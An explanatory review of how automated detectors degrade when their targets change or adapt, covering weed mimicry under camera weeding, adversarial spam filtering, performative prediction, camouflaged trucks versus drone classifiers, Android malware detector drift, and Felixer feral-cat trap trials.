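In 2023, Guy Coleman and colleagues asked in the journal *Weed Research* whether image-based weeding could select for crop mimicry as well. GROW, a weed-management network, sets out his reasoning in the article *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*. If people weeding rice by hand could cause mimicry, he sees no reason why algorithms couldn't. He is more worried about algorithms because farmers will use them more often and over much larger areas. He also warns against guiding both a sprayer and a tillage tool with the same algorithm, because weeds would then face the same selection from both.

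Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, replies in the same article that, unlike human weeders, machines don't get tired or bored, and that they can use more cues than the eye can. For example, a weed with the same leaf shape and colour as the crop may still reflect infrared light differently.

In the model, extra cues help by lowering the lookalikes' survival rate, but each survivor leaves ten seedlings, so the lookalikes' numbers fall only if fewer than 10% survive. If an infrared sensor cut the rate from 60% to 30%, their numbers would still triple each year, and they would still reach 69% of the population in three seasons. Selection would then favour any weeds that also matched the crop in infrared. Herbicide resistance shows that selection can act on traits nobody can see, although a weed that has to match the crop in several ways at once may take much longer to appear.

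As the weeds come to resemble the crop more, the machine has to destroy more crop plants to catch the same number of weeds. Law says programmers and users will have to decide whether they would rather destroy crop plants or miss weeds.

GROW's article describes no field where camera-based weeding has produced a mimic. Coleman's team was running greenhouse experiments with an algorithm that distinguishes wheat from annual ryegrass. The researchers were crossing ryegrass plants to see how the population changed under image-based selection, but the work was at an early stage and they had no results to report. The concern is therefore extrapolated from hand weeding and herbicides. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many seasons the change would take on a real farm.

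### A spam filter and its opponent

When the opponent is a person, researchers can model the contest as a game. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues did this for spam in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They point out that learning methods designed for drift allow the data to change over time but don't treat the change as a response to the classifier.

Their standard filter gives each email a score:

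score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter blocks any email whose score exceeds a threshold. Words typical of spam raise the score, and words typical of ordinary mail lower it. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can only add words. The spammer loses one point for each added word and gains 20 for getting an email through, so the spammer looks for the fewest words that bring the score below the threshold and gives up if that would take more than 20.

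Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates this. Write A(x) for what the spammer's best strategy turns an email x into. When an email x′ arrives, the filter works out which original spam emails the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P_after(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′

An email that a few innocent words keep just below the old threshold now looks suspicious, because disguised spam would look the same.

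They tested both filters on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results when blocking a legitimate email counted as ten times worse than letting spam through:

| Spammer's tactic | Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 94 | 2 |
| Adds words | Standard | 481 | 2 |
| Adds words | Anticipates the spammer | 93 | 0 |
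| Swaps in synonyms | Standard | 408 | 2 |
| Swaps in synonyms | Anticipates the spammer | 164 | 1 |

The standard filter's miss rate rose from 20% to 100% after a single move by the spammer. In the weed model, lookalikes took three seasons to raise the miss rate to 57%. A filter that anticipated the spammer regained all of the original performance when the spammer added words, and most of it when the spammer used synonyms. It also raised fewer false alarms, because a spammer who disguises every email rarely sends one that looks like ordinary spam, so an email that does is more likely to be legitimate.

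These results are close to a best case for the filter. The anticipating filter was given the tactics the spammer could use, the penalty for each change, and the way the spammer would choose between them. The spammer assumed that the filter had none of this information. A real spammer might use a tactic the filter's designers hadn't thought of, in which case the sum would cover the wrong emails.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer learning from the filter's latest decisions. In the version where the spammer added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer filled emails with the most innocent-looking words until the filter learned that those words were common in spam. Once the spammer dropped them, they became rare in spam and looked innocent again, so the spammer went back to them. The anticipating filter still did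 better than the standard one in every round.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Operators commonly respond to a changed target by retraining the system on recent data. If the target then reacts to the retrained system, they have to retrain it again, and this cycle may never end. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which it does end.

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it is meant to predict. For instance, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A spam filter's predictions are performative because its rule influences what spammers send.

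Write θ for the model's parameters, such as the weights in the weed example, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once that model is in use. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on a case Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the cases the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

The difficulty is that θ appears twice. Changing the model changes both its answers and the cases it has to answer. Ordinary retraining ignores this and fits the next model to the data that the current one produced:

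θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E_{Z ~ D(θ_t)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the world reacts. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε times that amount. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, so a large γ means the data determine those values precisely. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

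The proof shows that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, the gap between successive models at least halves each round and is less than a thousandth of its original size after ten rounds. If the number is 1 or more, the proof no longer guarantees convergence, and Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining never converges.

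In one of their simplest examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0, and each is as wrong as it can be. The best choice is to predict ½ and stop retraining. A tiny change that moves the prediction across ½ reverses the outcome, so no value of ε is large enough to describe the reaction. An opponent who switches to a new trick as soon as the old one stops working can cause the same problem.

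Perdomo and colleagues also used data on 18,357 people to simulate a lender. Applicants could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. The lender's model settled within a few rounds of retraining when applicants reacted weakly, but did not settle when they reacted strongly. The applicant data were real, but the researchers invented the reactions, so the simulation illustrates the theorem without showing how real borrowers behave.

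Retraining can settle on a model that isn't the best one available. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the model with the lowest performative risk does at least as well as any stable one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data. A stable model is therefore close to the best if the world reacts weakly to it, but if the reaction is strong, a spam filter could settle at a point where much of the spam gets through and further retraining doesn't help.

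*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes cases respond smoothly to the model, whereas the other approaches it surveys represent what the people involved want. This makes performative prediction easier to apply than Dalvi and colleagues' game when nobody knows the opponent's costs, but someone still has to estimate ε. The condition on γ is also a poor fit for neural networks, whose loss usually has many low points. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by making the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

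A more serious limitation for detectors of pests and criminals is that Perdomo and colleagues assume D(θ) depends only on the current model, so the same model produces the same data whenever it is used. The weeds in the table break this assumption, because one unchanged machine faced a population with 1% lookalikes in its first season and 95% in its fourth. Spammers also break it if they discover a new trick while the filter stays the same. The theorem suits loan applicants better, since they adjust to whatever rule is in force.

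### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold, contrasting patterns began to circulate on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, reported that the paint appeared intended to confuse machine vision. Ukraine was expanding its drone strikes on Russian supply routes at the time, partly with the US-made Hornet, whose software can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence technology platform, said a human always authorises the strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026).

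Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint makes the trucks look unlike the images used to train the drones' classifiers. He expects any particular pattern to have a "brief shelf life". In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Laboratory, he describes a cycle in which developers retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted trucks, the Russians change the paint, and the developers start again. In *Zebra Trucks*, a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Chapple attributes the same view to AI experts generally. Brave1 says that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers keep adapting.

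Each round of adaptation has drawbacks for both sides. The paint makes a truck more conspicuous to people, so Newdick thinks it is useful only where no human is likely to be watching, even through a camera. Retraining carries a risk for civilians. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the peace organisation Project Ploughshares, warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a similar-looking logo on a civilian vehicle.

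Whether the paint works is unknown. The evidence that it exists is photographic, and its purpose is inferred, though the experts quoted find the inference convincing. None of the reports compares how often drones hit painted and unpainted trucks, or gives the number of trucks involved. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the paint doubted that it would affect modern algorithms, and Marijan says its effectiveness depends on which sensors the drones mainly use.

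Human involvement makes the effect harder to measure, because an operator may recognise a truck that the software has missed. In July, the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) still described battlefield drones as flown by remote human operators. Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) argues that armies should try to deceive automated classifiers as well as enemy commanders. Maurin fought in Ukraine and founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial reason to say that deception works. But in October he still called its effect on classifiers a proposal and "not an observed result".

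## How fast do malware detectors go out of date?

Researchers have been counting missed Android malware for more than a decade, whereas nobody has published counts of how often drones miss Russia's striped trucks. An app is a file, so a copy saved in 2013 is identical to what a phone would have downloaded then. AndroZoo, a research archive, holds more than 24 million apps along with antivirus verdicts on them. A researcher can train a detector on old apps and immediately test it, unchanged, on apps from the following ten years, while a field trial of a Felixer has to wait for cats to walk past.

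The archive preserves the files but not the servers that the malware contacted, so *The Illusion of Success* (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026) leaves out detectors that monitor apps while they run. Most of the long-term record covers detectors that inspect an app's files.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

Researchers often pool apps from many years and set aside a random share for testing. They may then test a detector on a malicious app from 2012 after training it on apps from 2015, including later versions of the same malware. This gives the detector an advantage it would not have in use, when later apps do not yet exist.

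Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*, tested detectors with and without separating malware by date. In one task, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, sorted malware into its ten most common families (groups of related programs). It got 94% right when the researchers ignored the dates, but only 37% when it trained on malware from 2008–2012 and had to sort later malware.

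A realistic test trains a detector on apps from one period and tests it on apps from a later one. Even then, some labels can be wrong, because antivirus programs may change whether they classify an app as malware two years after it appears, as Tegegn and Rubin point out. Developers can either train on some wrong labels or wait for the labels to settle and release a detector that is already two years behind.

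### A detector left unchanged since 2014

Haque and colleagues presented LAMDA, a collection of Android apps, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It contains 1,008,381 apps, 369,906 of them malware. The apps date from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which AndroZoo had no usable entries. LAMDA represents each app with 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for permission to send text messages.

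The researchers trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. They then tested the same detectors, without updates, on apps from later years. These are the results for LightGBM, a method that builds a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before:

| Test apps | F1 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
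|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% (± 28.2) | 50.5% (± 30.8) | 1.9% (± 1.0) |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% (± 27.3) | 64.1% (± 23.0) | 1.3% (± 1.0) |

The other three detectors did similarly poorly, with F1 scores between 42% and 48% for 2018–2025. The starting score is slightly inflated because the held-out apps, from the end of 2013, are older than about half of the training data.

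The figures after ± are standard deviations across years and training runs, and they are very large. The middle row covers only 2016 and 2017. If most of the spread lies between those years, LightGBM missed about 20% of malware in 2016 and about 80% in 2017. This is consistent with the sharp fall in F1 that Haque and colleagues report between the two years. F1 then recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 and dropped again between 2023 and 2024, so a detector's age is a poor guide to how much it misses in any particular year.

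The low F1 for recent years is partly due to how few of the apps are malware. LAMDA has only 794 malware apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, compared with more than 44,000 harmless ones in each year. At the average false-alarm rate of 1.3%, LightGBM would flag about 580 harmless apps from 2025, so its F1 for that year would be about 7% even if it caught all 23 malicious ones. The miss rate doesn't depend on the number of harmless apps, but 23 malicious apps are too few to measure it well.

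The false-alarm rate stayed low and even fell. Haque and colleagues think this is because harmless apps changed less than malware did. Tegegn and Rubin saw a similar pattern in their tests and suggest that most detectors label an app as benign if it doesn't resemble anything in the training data. If so, a detector that recognises less and less malware may also flag fewer harmless apps, and an operator who watched only for false alarms would wrongly think it was improving.

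### Which features drift

Haque and colleagues compared how often each feature occurred in different years and found that the differences grew as the years got further apart. They point to changes in permissions, calls to Android's programming interface, and intent filters, which declare the kinds of message an app responds to.

The features that most influenced a neural network detector's classifications also changed over time. The researchers listed the top 100 for each month, and the lists for consecutive months typically shared only about 18 features (a Jaccard distance of about 0.9). Each list was based on just 100 test apps, so some of this turnover is probably due to chance.

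Malware also became more varied. The tool that Haque and colleagues used to identify families couldn't group 3% of the malware from 2013 with any other app. For malware from 2021, that share was 84%. The share was 52% in 2018, but the detectors did worse that year than in 2019–2022, so greater variety alone doesn't explain the misses.

### A classifier that uses only package names

Papers that introduce Android malware detectors typically report an F1 of about 95%. Tegegn and Rubin found 158 such papers and looked for detectors they could run themselves. Only 27 had public code. They excluded two that needed to run the apps, and 15 of the remaining 25 wouldn't work without major repairs. They chose six of the other ten, including Drebin, a widely used detector from 2014 whose features LAMDA borrows, and DetectBERT (2024), which applies a language model to an app's code.

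They collected 115,558 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2011 to 2023, and tried to remove the known sources of error by using only apps from Google Play, keeping one version of each, obtaining fresh antivirus verdicts, and balancing malware and harmless apps within each year. For a second collection, they combined harmless AndroZoo apps with malware from another archive, VirusShare. In each test, they trained the detectors on two years of apps and tested them on the next two. They moved the starting year forward one year at a time, which gave ten tests on the first collection and eight on the second.

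On AndroZoo, the detectors' average F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5%, depending on the period. Within a period, the detectors usually scored similarly, and they made many of the same mistakes in the period the researchers examined most closely. More training data didn't guarantee better results. The period with the largest training set (34,620 apps) had the highest average miss rate, at 47%. Drebin did better on recent apps than on apps from around the time of its release.

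Tegegn and Rubin then built a deliberately bad detector. It uses the same learning method as Drebin, but its only features are the names of packages, the units developers use to organise their code. A malware author can rename a package without changing what the code does. Even so, the detector's F1 was on average only about 5 points below that of Drebin, the best of the six detectors overall, and in one period it beat all six.

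The name-based detector's success means that even a carefully cleaned collection contains shortcuts that still help on apps from the next two years. It doesn't make package names a good way to find malware. The six published detectors may rely on these shortcuts too, although this result doesn't prove that they do.

### Is the malware changing, or the collection?

If a detector relies on a pattern peculiar to one collection, its score depends on how long the pattern lasts. The VirusShare tests show how such a pattern can hide decay. On AndroZoo, the detectors missed an average of 20% of malware in the first test year and 33% in the second, compared with 14% and 16% on VirusShare.

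VirusShare's malware is unlikely to have stopped evolving. Tegegn and Rubin's explanation is that the malicious and harmless apps came from different archives, whose differences persisted from year to year. For example, the malware averaged 7.3 megabytes and the harmless apps 17.5. A detector that used only file size had an average precision of 72% on VirusShare, compared with 52% on AndroZoo, where guessing would give 50%.

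Conversely, if a pattern disappears because the archive starts gathering apps from different places, a detector that relied on it will do worse even if malware in general hasn't changed. This could explain some of the decay measured on LAMDA, since Haque and colleagues did not restrict it to one app store, whereas Tegegn and Rubin used apps from only one. Haque and colleagues also ran the same four detectors on API Graph, an older collection. LightGBM, trained on apps from 2012, had an F1 of 86% for 2013, 67% for 2014 and 68% for 2015–2018. This suggests that a detector gets much worse within two years and then levels off.

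Other experiments have found faster decay. Sabbah and colleagues cite one by Chen and colleagues in which the F1 score of a detector trained on a year of apps fell from 99% to 76% within six months.

All these F1 scores would be lower in ordinary use, where malware is rarer. When Tegegn and Rubin reduced malware from half of the test apps to a tenth, F1 fell by an average of 19.7 points. They note that less than 1% of apps on Google Play are malicious. If the share were exactly 1%, LightGBM's initial error rates on LAMDA would give an F1 of about 42% before any decay.

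### What went wrong in 2017

Several of these studies include apps from 2016 and 2017, so the same change can be compared across collections. The LAMDA figures in this table are the LightGBM estimates given above, and the others are averages for Tegegn and Rubin's detectors.

| Source of malware | Training years | Missed in 2016 | Missed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (LAMDA) | 2013–2014 | About 20% | About 80% |
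| AndroZoo (Tegegn and Rubin) | 2014–2015 | 25% | 69% |
| VirusShare (Tegegn and Rubin) | 2014–2015 | 14% | 20% |

The miss rate jumped in both sets of AndroZoo apps but rose only slightly for VirusShare's malware. This suggests much of the jump came from something common in AndroZoo's 2017 malware and less common elsewhere, though differences between the archives may also have made VirusShare's malware easier to spot.

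A likely explanation comes from an earlier study, *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), in which Chow, Kan and colleagues investigated why detectors did worse on a collection of apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained one detector on apps from the first six months. For each later month, they trained a second detector on those apps plus half of that month's, then tested both on the other half. If the extra apps helped a lot, they must have contained something the original training data lacked.

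Most of the loss came from the rise of two malware families, Airpush and Dnotua. Adding newer harmless apps to the training data made little difference, while adding samples of Dnotua improved detection considerably. To keep the analysis manageable, Chow and colleagues examined only the five largest of the 177 families in the collection. By their numbering of the months, Dnotua began to reduce detection around January 2017. Its features were also among those that changed most abruptly in LAMDA around 2017–2018. Dnotua may therefore account for much of the jump in the table, but confirming this would need a direct test.

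Whatever changed in 2017 had probably begun in 2016. When Tegegn and Rubin trained their detectors on apps from 2015–2016 instead of 2014–2015, the average miss rate for 2017 fell from 69% to 17%. In this case, how much a detector missed depended less on how old it was than on whether its training data included early examples of what was about to become common.

Some of the missed apps may not have been malware. When Haque and colleagues checked more recent antivirus verdicts, 5% of LAMDA's 2017 malware now counted as benign, the highest share for any year. Another 48% were flagged by fewer antivirus engines than before. Mislabelled apps could have inflated the 2017 miss rate somewhat, but 5% is far too few to explain the jump.

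### Do other features or algorithms last longer?

Sabbah and colleagues looked for a type of detector that stays accurate for longer. Their main collection covers 2008 to 2020 and includes static features, which come from an app's files, and dynamic features, which record what the app does when it runs. After training on apps from 2008–2014, a random forest using static features was 95% accurate on later apps, compared with 76% for one using dynamic features. Dynamic features could reasonably be expected to last longer, because malware can disguise its code more easily than it can avoid doing harm. However, the dynamic features in this study were counts of requests to the operating system, a crude record of behaviour, and a more detailed record might last longer.

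Every type of feature drifted to some extent, and the choice among seven conventional algorithms made little difference. The researchers used the algorithms' default settings, so careful tuning might have produced larger differences. But the result agrees with Tegegn and Rubin's finding that the choice of apps affects the score more than the choice of detector.

Sabbah and colleagues also tested two large language models, whose performance also varied from year to year. The test was weak because the models received each app as a list of 30 numbers and classified only ten apps per test year. A language model that can examine the code may do better. Sabbah and colleagues describe LAMD, a system by Qian and colleagues that picks out the security-critical parts of an app's code for a language model to analyse. LAMD's F1 stayed at about 90% over three successively later sets of apps, while Drebin's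 fell from 81% to 62%. However, a language model may have seen reports about the test malware in its training data, in which case the test would not measure how well it detects malware that is new to it.

Older detectors may also be easier to fool on purpose. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested detectors on apps from progressively later years, both unaltered and with small changes meant to fool the detectors. As the gap between the training and test years grew, the detectors became less accurate on unaltered apps, and in some set-ups the deliberate changes also did more damage. Retraining on all the earlier years reduced the problem but did not remove it. The study altered lists of features rather than working apps, so a real attacker might not be able to make all the same changes.

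### Commercial antivirus products

None of these studies follows a commercial product over time. Vendors update their products frequently and can combine learned detectors with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. LAMDA's detectors are like a product last updated in 2014, so the 64% miss rate is not an estimate for a phone with current antivirus software. Even new detectors are rarely compared with commercial antivirus programs, which only 3% of the papers in Tegegn and Rubin's review used as a baseline.

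LAMDA can't be used to test commercial antivirus engines, because its labels come from those engines. It labels malware as benign if every engine missed it, and leaves out malware that only a few engines caught. A test against these labels would therefore omit the engines' worst failures.

For 91% of LAMDA's malware from 2013, more engines flag the app now than when AndroZoo recorded its original verdict. Updates therefore helped many products recognise malware they had previously missed, but some people may already have installed it by then. For regularly updated products, the important figure is how long new malware circulates before an update covers it, but neither LAMDA nor Tegegn and Rubin's study measures this.

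## What have field trials of pest-killing and weed-killing machines found?

Felixers have been tried outdoors for months in deserts, farmland and forests across Australia, often with the firing mechanism switched on. These trials show how often the device recognises a cat and what happens when it fires. In the malware studies, by contrast, researchers ran the detectors on saved files, so the detectors blocked nothing.

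### How the lasers and the camera judge an animal

The Felixer's four laser range-finders form a diamond, with two activation beams at the sides and two blocking beams at the top and bottom. Rickards and colleagues explain that a walking cat's legs briefly interrupt the bottom beam, so the device rejects an animal only if the interruption lasts longer than that.

The device also times how long an animal takes to pass between the left and right beams. Most cats and foxes in the early trials by Read and colleagues took 250 to 600 milliseconds, while kangaroos and wallabies were usually slower or faster. If something breaks the top beam, the device shuts down for about a minute, in case a tall animal then crouches. Even so, one stationary kangaroo counted as a target after it stretched its head across one side beam and reached the other 1.3 seconds later.

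Every Felixer photographs whatever breaks its beams. Older models only store the picture for people to check, while newer camera models run it through trained software to help identify the animal. The Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group, says recent models can also be stopped from firing by a Bluetooth pet collar nearby.

### Six trials, six recognition rates

The early trials had the highest recognition rates. Read and colleagues' devices recognised 54 of 66 passing cats at sites in South Australia. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) then described a six-week trial of 20 Felixers in a fenced desert paddock in the same state. The devices fired at 33 of 43 passing cats and at nothing else.

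Later trials had lower recognition rates. In the Pilbara, a dry region of Western Australia, Felixer devices recognised 11 of 25 cats, according to the Department of Biodiversity, Conservation and Attractions' *Felixer feral cat grooming trap trials in the presence of northern quolls*. Wayne, Chambers and colleagues tested the device in the jarrah forests of the state's south-west (*Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, 2023).

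| Trial | Cat passes recognised | Non-target passes classed as targets |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, five sites (Read and colleagues) | 82% | At least 42 of about 1,260 |
| South Australia, fenced paddock (Moseby and colleagues) | 77% | 0 of 1,024 |
| Mainly Tasmania (Rickards and colleagues) | 48% | 23% of devil passes, 0.2% of spotted-tailed quoll passes |
| Sturt National Park, New South Wales (Pedler and colleagues) | 26% | 11 of 16,277 |
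| Pilbara (Department of Biodiversity, Conservation and Attractions) | 44% | 0 of about 1,280 |
| Jarrah forest (Wayne and colleagues) | 31–69%, depending on how the device was set | 29 of 8,029 |

The device's lower rates in later trials could be due to distance from the South Australian sites where its designers first tested it, or to a change in its software. Pedler and colleagues say that the manufacturer made the software stricter after the early trials, and that those trials would probably have had similarly low rates with the later version. Separating the two causes would require running the same software at every site.

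The rate also depends on whether the device is armed. In the jarrah forest, Felixers recognised 52% or 69% of passing cats in photo-only mode, depending on the setting, but 31% or 42% when they were firing. Both modes use the same algorithm. Wayne and colleagues aren't certain why the rates differed, but think the likely reason is that cats are unharmed by an unarmed device and often die after meeting an armed one.

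For example, suppose two cats each pass a Felixer once a night for ten nights, and the device always recognises the first cat and never the second. In photo-only mode, it recognises 10 of 20 passes, or 50%. In firing mode, the first cat dies after its first pass while the second makes all ten of its passes, so the device recognises 1 of 11, or 9%. The rate falls because 10 of the 11 passes are by the cat it misses, although its ability to recognise each cat is unchanged.

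For the same reason, the share of passes that a device misses can differ greatly from the share of cats that escape it. A device with an independent 26% chance of firing each time a cat passed would fire at 78% of cats within five passes. In the fenced paddock, Moseby and colleagues found that the devices hit at least three cats that they had missed on an earlier pass.

The chances of a Felixer firing at a cat aren't always independent from one pass to the next, though. When a young cat got into a fenced wildlife reserve at Sturt, it passed Felixers six times before one fired at it successfully on the seventh. Pedler and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small for the height of the beams. A cat that crosses at a bad angle may cross at a better one the next night, but a cat that is too small for the beams will remain so until it grows or someone adjusts the device.

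### Why the device confused devils with cats

Rickards and colleagues expected the devices to have trouble with quolls, which are spotted, meat-eating marsupials that can weigh about as much as a cat. In 4,376 passes by identifiable animals, the devices classed 1 of 507 spotted-tailed quoll passes and none of 154 eastern quoll passes as targets. They classed 122 of 528 Tasmanian devil passes (23.1%) as targets, almost half the 48.1% rate for cats.

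The photographs suggest that quolls were safe because they differ from cats in size, body shape and gait, which are the features the device measures. Eastern quolls are small enough to break the bottom beam and only one of the side beams. Spotted-tailed quolls are bigger, but their legs are shorter than a cat's, so their bodies probably block the bottom beam. Most quolls also ran past with their front and back legs bunched together or stretched far apart, while the cats typically walked. Devils resemble cats in all three features, and the lasers don't record the black fur and heavy head that a person would notice.

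This problem did not show up in the mainland tests. Read and colleagues reported no errors with medium-sized marsupials, a group that included possums, bettongs, bilbies and quolls, but the tests involved no devils and only one quoll, a western quoll. They counted tammar wallabies separately, and the devices wrongly classed 21 of 218 wallaby passes as targets. Most of those errors came from one device on which an uncleared rock blocked the bottom beam. Newer devices in the jarrah forest made the same error in 4 of 846 passes by tammar wallabies.

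Some of the Tasmanian rates come from very few animal passes. The published beam rule should exclude wombats because their bellies are low, but the devices classed 3 of 25 wombat passes (12%) as targets. With so few passes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 31%. For hares and rabbits, the devices made one error in 11 passes (9%). Wayne and colleagues cite two errors in 1,891 rabbit passes elsewhere, so the higher Tasmanian rate was probably due to chance.

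The devil rate is more reliable, but the 528 passes came from fewer than 528 devils. Captive animals made some of these passes, which let the researchers record many in a short time. Repeated passes by one captive devil along the same path provide less evidence than passes by different wild devils. The devices classed young devils as targets slightly more often than adults, but the researchers considered the difference too small to matter biologically.

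### When most shots hit the wrong animal

A device that recognises cats twice as often as it mistakes devils for cats can still fire mostly at devils. Take a Tasmanian site where cats pass 100 times and devils pass 400 times. At the rates in the trial, an armed Felixer would fire

100 × 0.481 ≈ 48 times at cats

400 × 0.231 ≈ 92 times at devils

Of its 140 shots, 92 would hit a devil, which is about two thirds. The proportion depends on how common devils are compared with cats:

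| Devil passes per 100 cat passes | Shots at cats | Shots at devils | Share of shots at devils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 48 | 6 | 11% |
| 100 | 48 | 23 | 32% |
| 400 | 48 | 92 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 231 | 83% |

When Tasmanian devils pass the machine slightly more than twice as often as cats, they receive more than half of the shots. Four hundred passes by spotted-tailed quolls would lead to about one shot.

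By the same calculation, where devils outnumber cats four to one, the device's false-alarm rate for devils would have to fall from 23.1% to about 0.6% to keep shots at devils below 5% of all shots. The device would also have to recognise cats at least as often as it does now.

A manager can't tell from the trial rates alone whether a site is suitable. Rickards and colleagues recommend surveying the wildlife there before arming a Felixer, and suggest using it on offshore islands that have cats but no devils. They also considered arming it only at certain times of year, because young devils are at more risk from a single shot. Devils now breed over a longer season than they used to, so the young would be safe for less of the year.

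### Conservative and standard settings

On laser-only Felixers, the conservative setting is stricter than the standard one because it applies extra checks to height, speed and leg movement.

The desert trial at Sturt gives the clearest measurement of how the setting affects firing at cats. Two laser-only models fired at 20% and 23% of passing cats on the conservative setting, and at 40% and 43% on the standard one. Errors involving kangaroos rose about fivefold on the standard setting but were rare on both. The standard-setting results come from the final months of the trial, so changes in season and software may have contributed to these differences.

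In the jarrah forest, the devices wrongly classed 1 of 4,296 non-target passes as a target on the conservative setting and 28 of 3,733 on the standard one. Most of the errors involved woylies, which are small hopping marsupials. Almost twice as many woylies passed on the standard setting, which is too small an increase to explain the difference in errors. At the standard setting's error rate for woylies, the 933 that passed on the conservative setting would have caused about ten errors, but all the animals together caused one.

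The improvement in recognising cats is less certain there. Armed devices fired at 31% of passing cats on the conservative setting and 42% on the standard one. Only 29 cats passed devices on the standard setting across the armed and unarmed trials combined, so the 11-point difference could easily be due to chance.

If the rates are taken at face value, they can be used to compare the settings. This is what they would mean at a site where cats pass 100 times and native animals 2,000 times:

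| Setting | Shots at cats | Shots at native animals |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 31 | 0.5 |
| Standard | 42 | 15 |

Switching to the standard setting leads to 11 more shots at cats and about 14.5 more at native animals, so it is worthwhile only if one wrong shot does less than about three quarters of the harm of one missed cat. The harm of a wrong shot depends on which animal is hit. Wayne and colleagues judged both settings safe in the jarrah forest because adults of the species concerned would survive a single shot, but a different judgement would be reasonable for a rarer or more vulnerable animal.

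Pedler and colleagues recommend the standard setting or the camera model for deserts without native animals the size of a cat. In Tasmania, the devices ran on the more permissive of their two settings for all but one week, and too few animals passed during that week to show whether the conservative setting would have spared the devils.

*Feral cat management tool*, guidance for Australian land managers, requires operators to run a Felixer in photo-only mode before arming it, and forbids arming it if it wrongly identifies more than 0.5% of non-target animals. A short trial can easily miss an error rate above this limit. A device with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 passes by non-target animals. It would take about 600 such passes without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.5%.

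Even a long trial could give false reassurance if the operator pools the results for all species. At the Tasmanian error rate, a device that made no other errors could stay within the limit as long as devils made up no more than about 2% of non-target passes, but it would still fire at nearly a quarter of the devils. Checking the error rate for each vulnerable species would reveal this, but would require enough passes by each one.

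### Does the camera solve the problem?

According to Reardon-Smith, the manufacturer added the camera software after Felixers fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs in places unlike the deserts it designed them for. Camera images show fur, ears and faces, which the lasers can't measure, so the software could in principle tell a devil from a cat.

At Sturt, the camera model fired at 44% of 123 passing cats, about the same as the laser-only models on their standard setting. It fired at no non-targets in 601 trap-nights (a trap-night is one device operating for one night), while the laser-only models made 11 such errors in 4,723. At that rate, 601 trap-nights would produce 1.4 errors on average, with about a one-in-four chance of none. The result is promising, but the trial was too small to show whether the camera model makes fewer errors than the laser-only models.

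Sturt also has no devils or koalas. Rickards and colleagues recommended testing the camera version on devils, since its success in ignoring kangaroos and tumbleweeds is little evidence of whether it would ignore an animal its software may never have been trained on. A tumbleweed rolling past in a dust storm triggered one of the laser-only models, and most of their other errors involved kangaroos moving slowly on all fours.

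Reardon-Smith reports that rangers and ecologists have to train the camera's software in each new setting, generally by running the device for several months without firing until it stops misidentifying the local animals. A national parks employee told her that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm." The need for local training suggests that the camera's definition of a cat, though easier to correct than the one it replaced, is still fixed and still depends on where its pictures came from.

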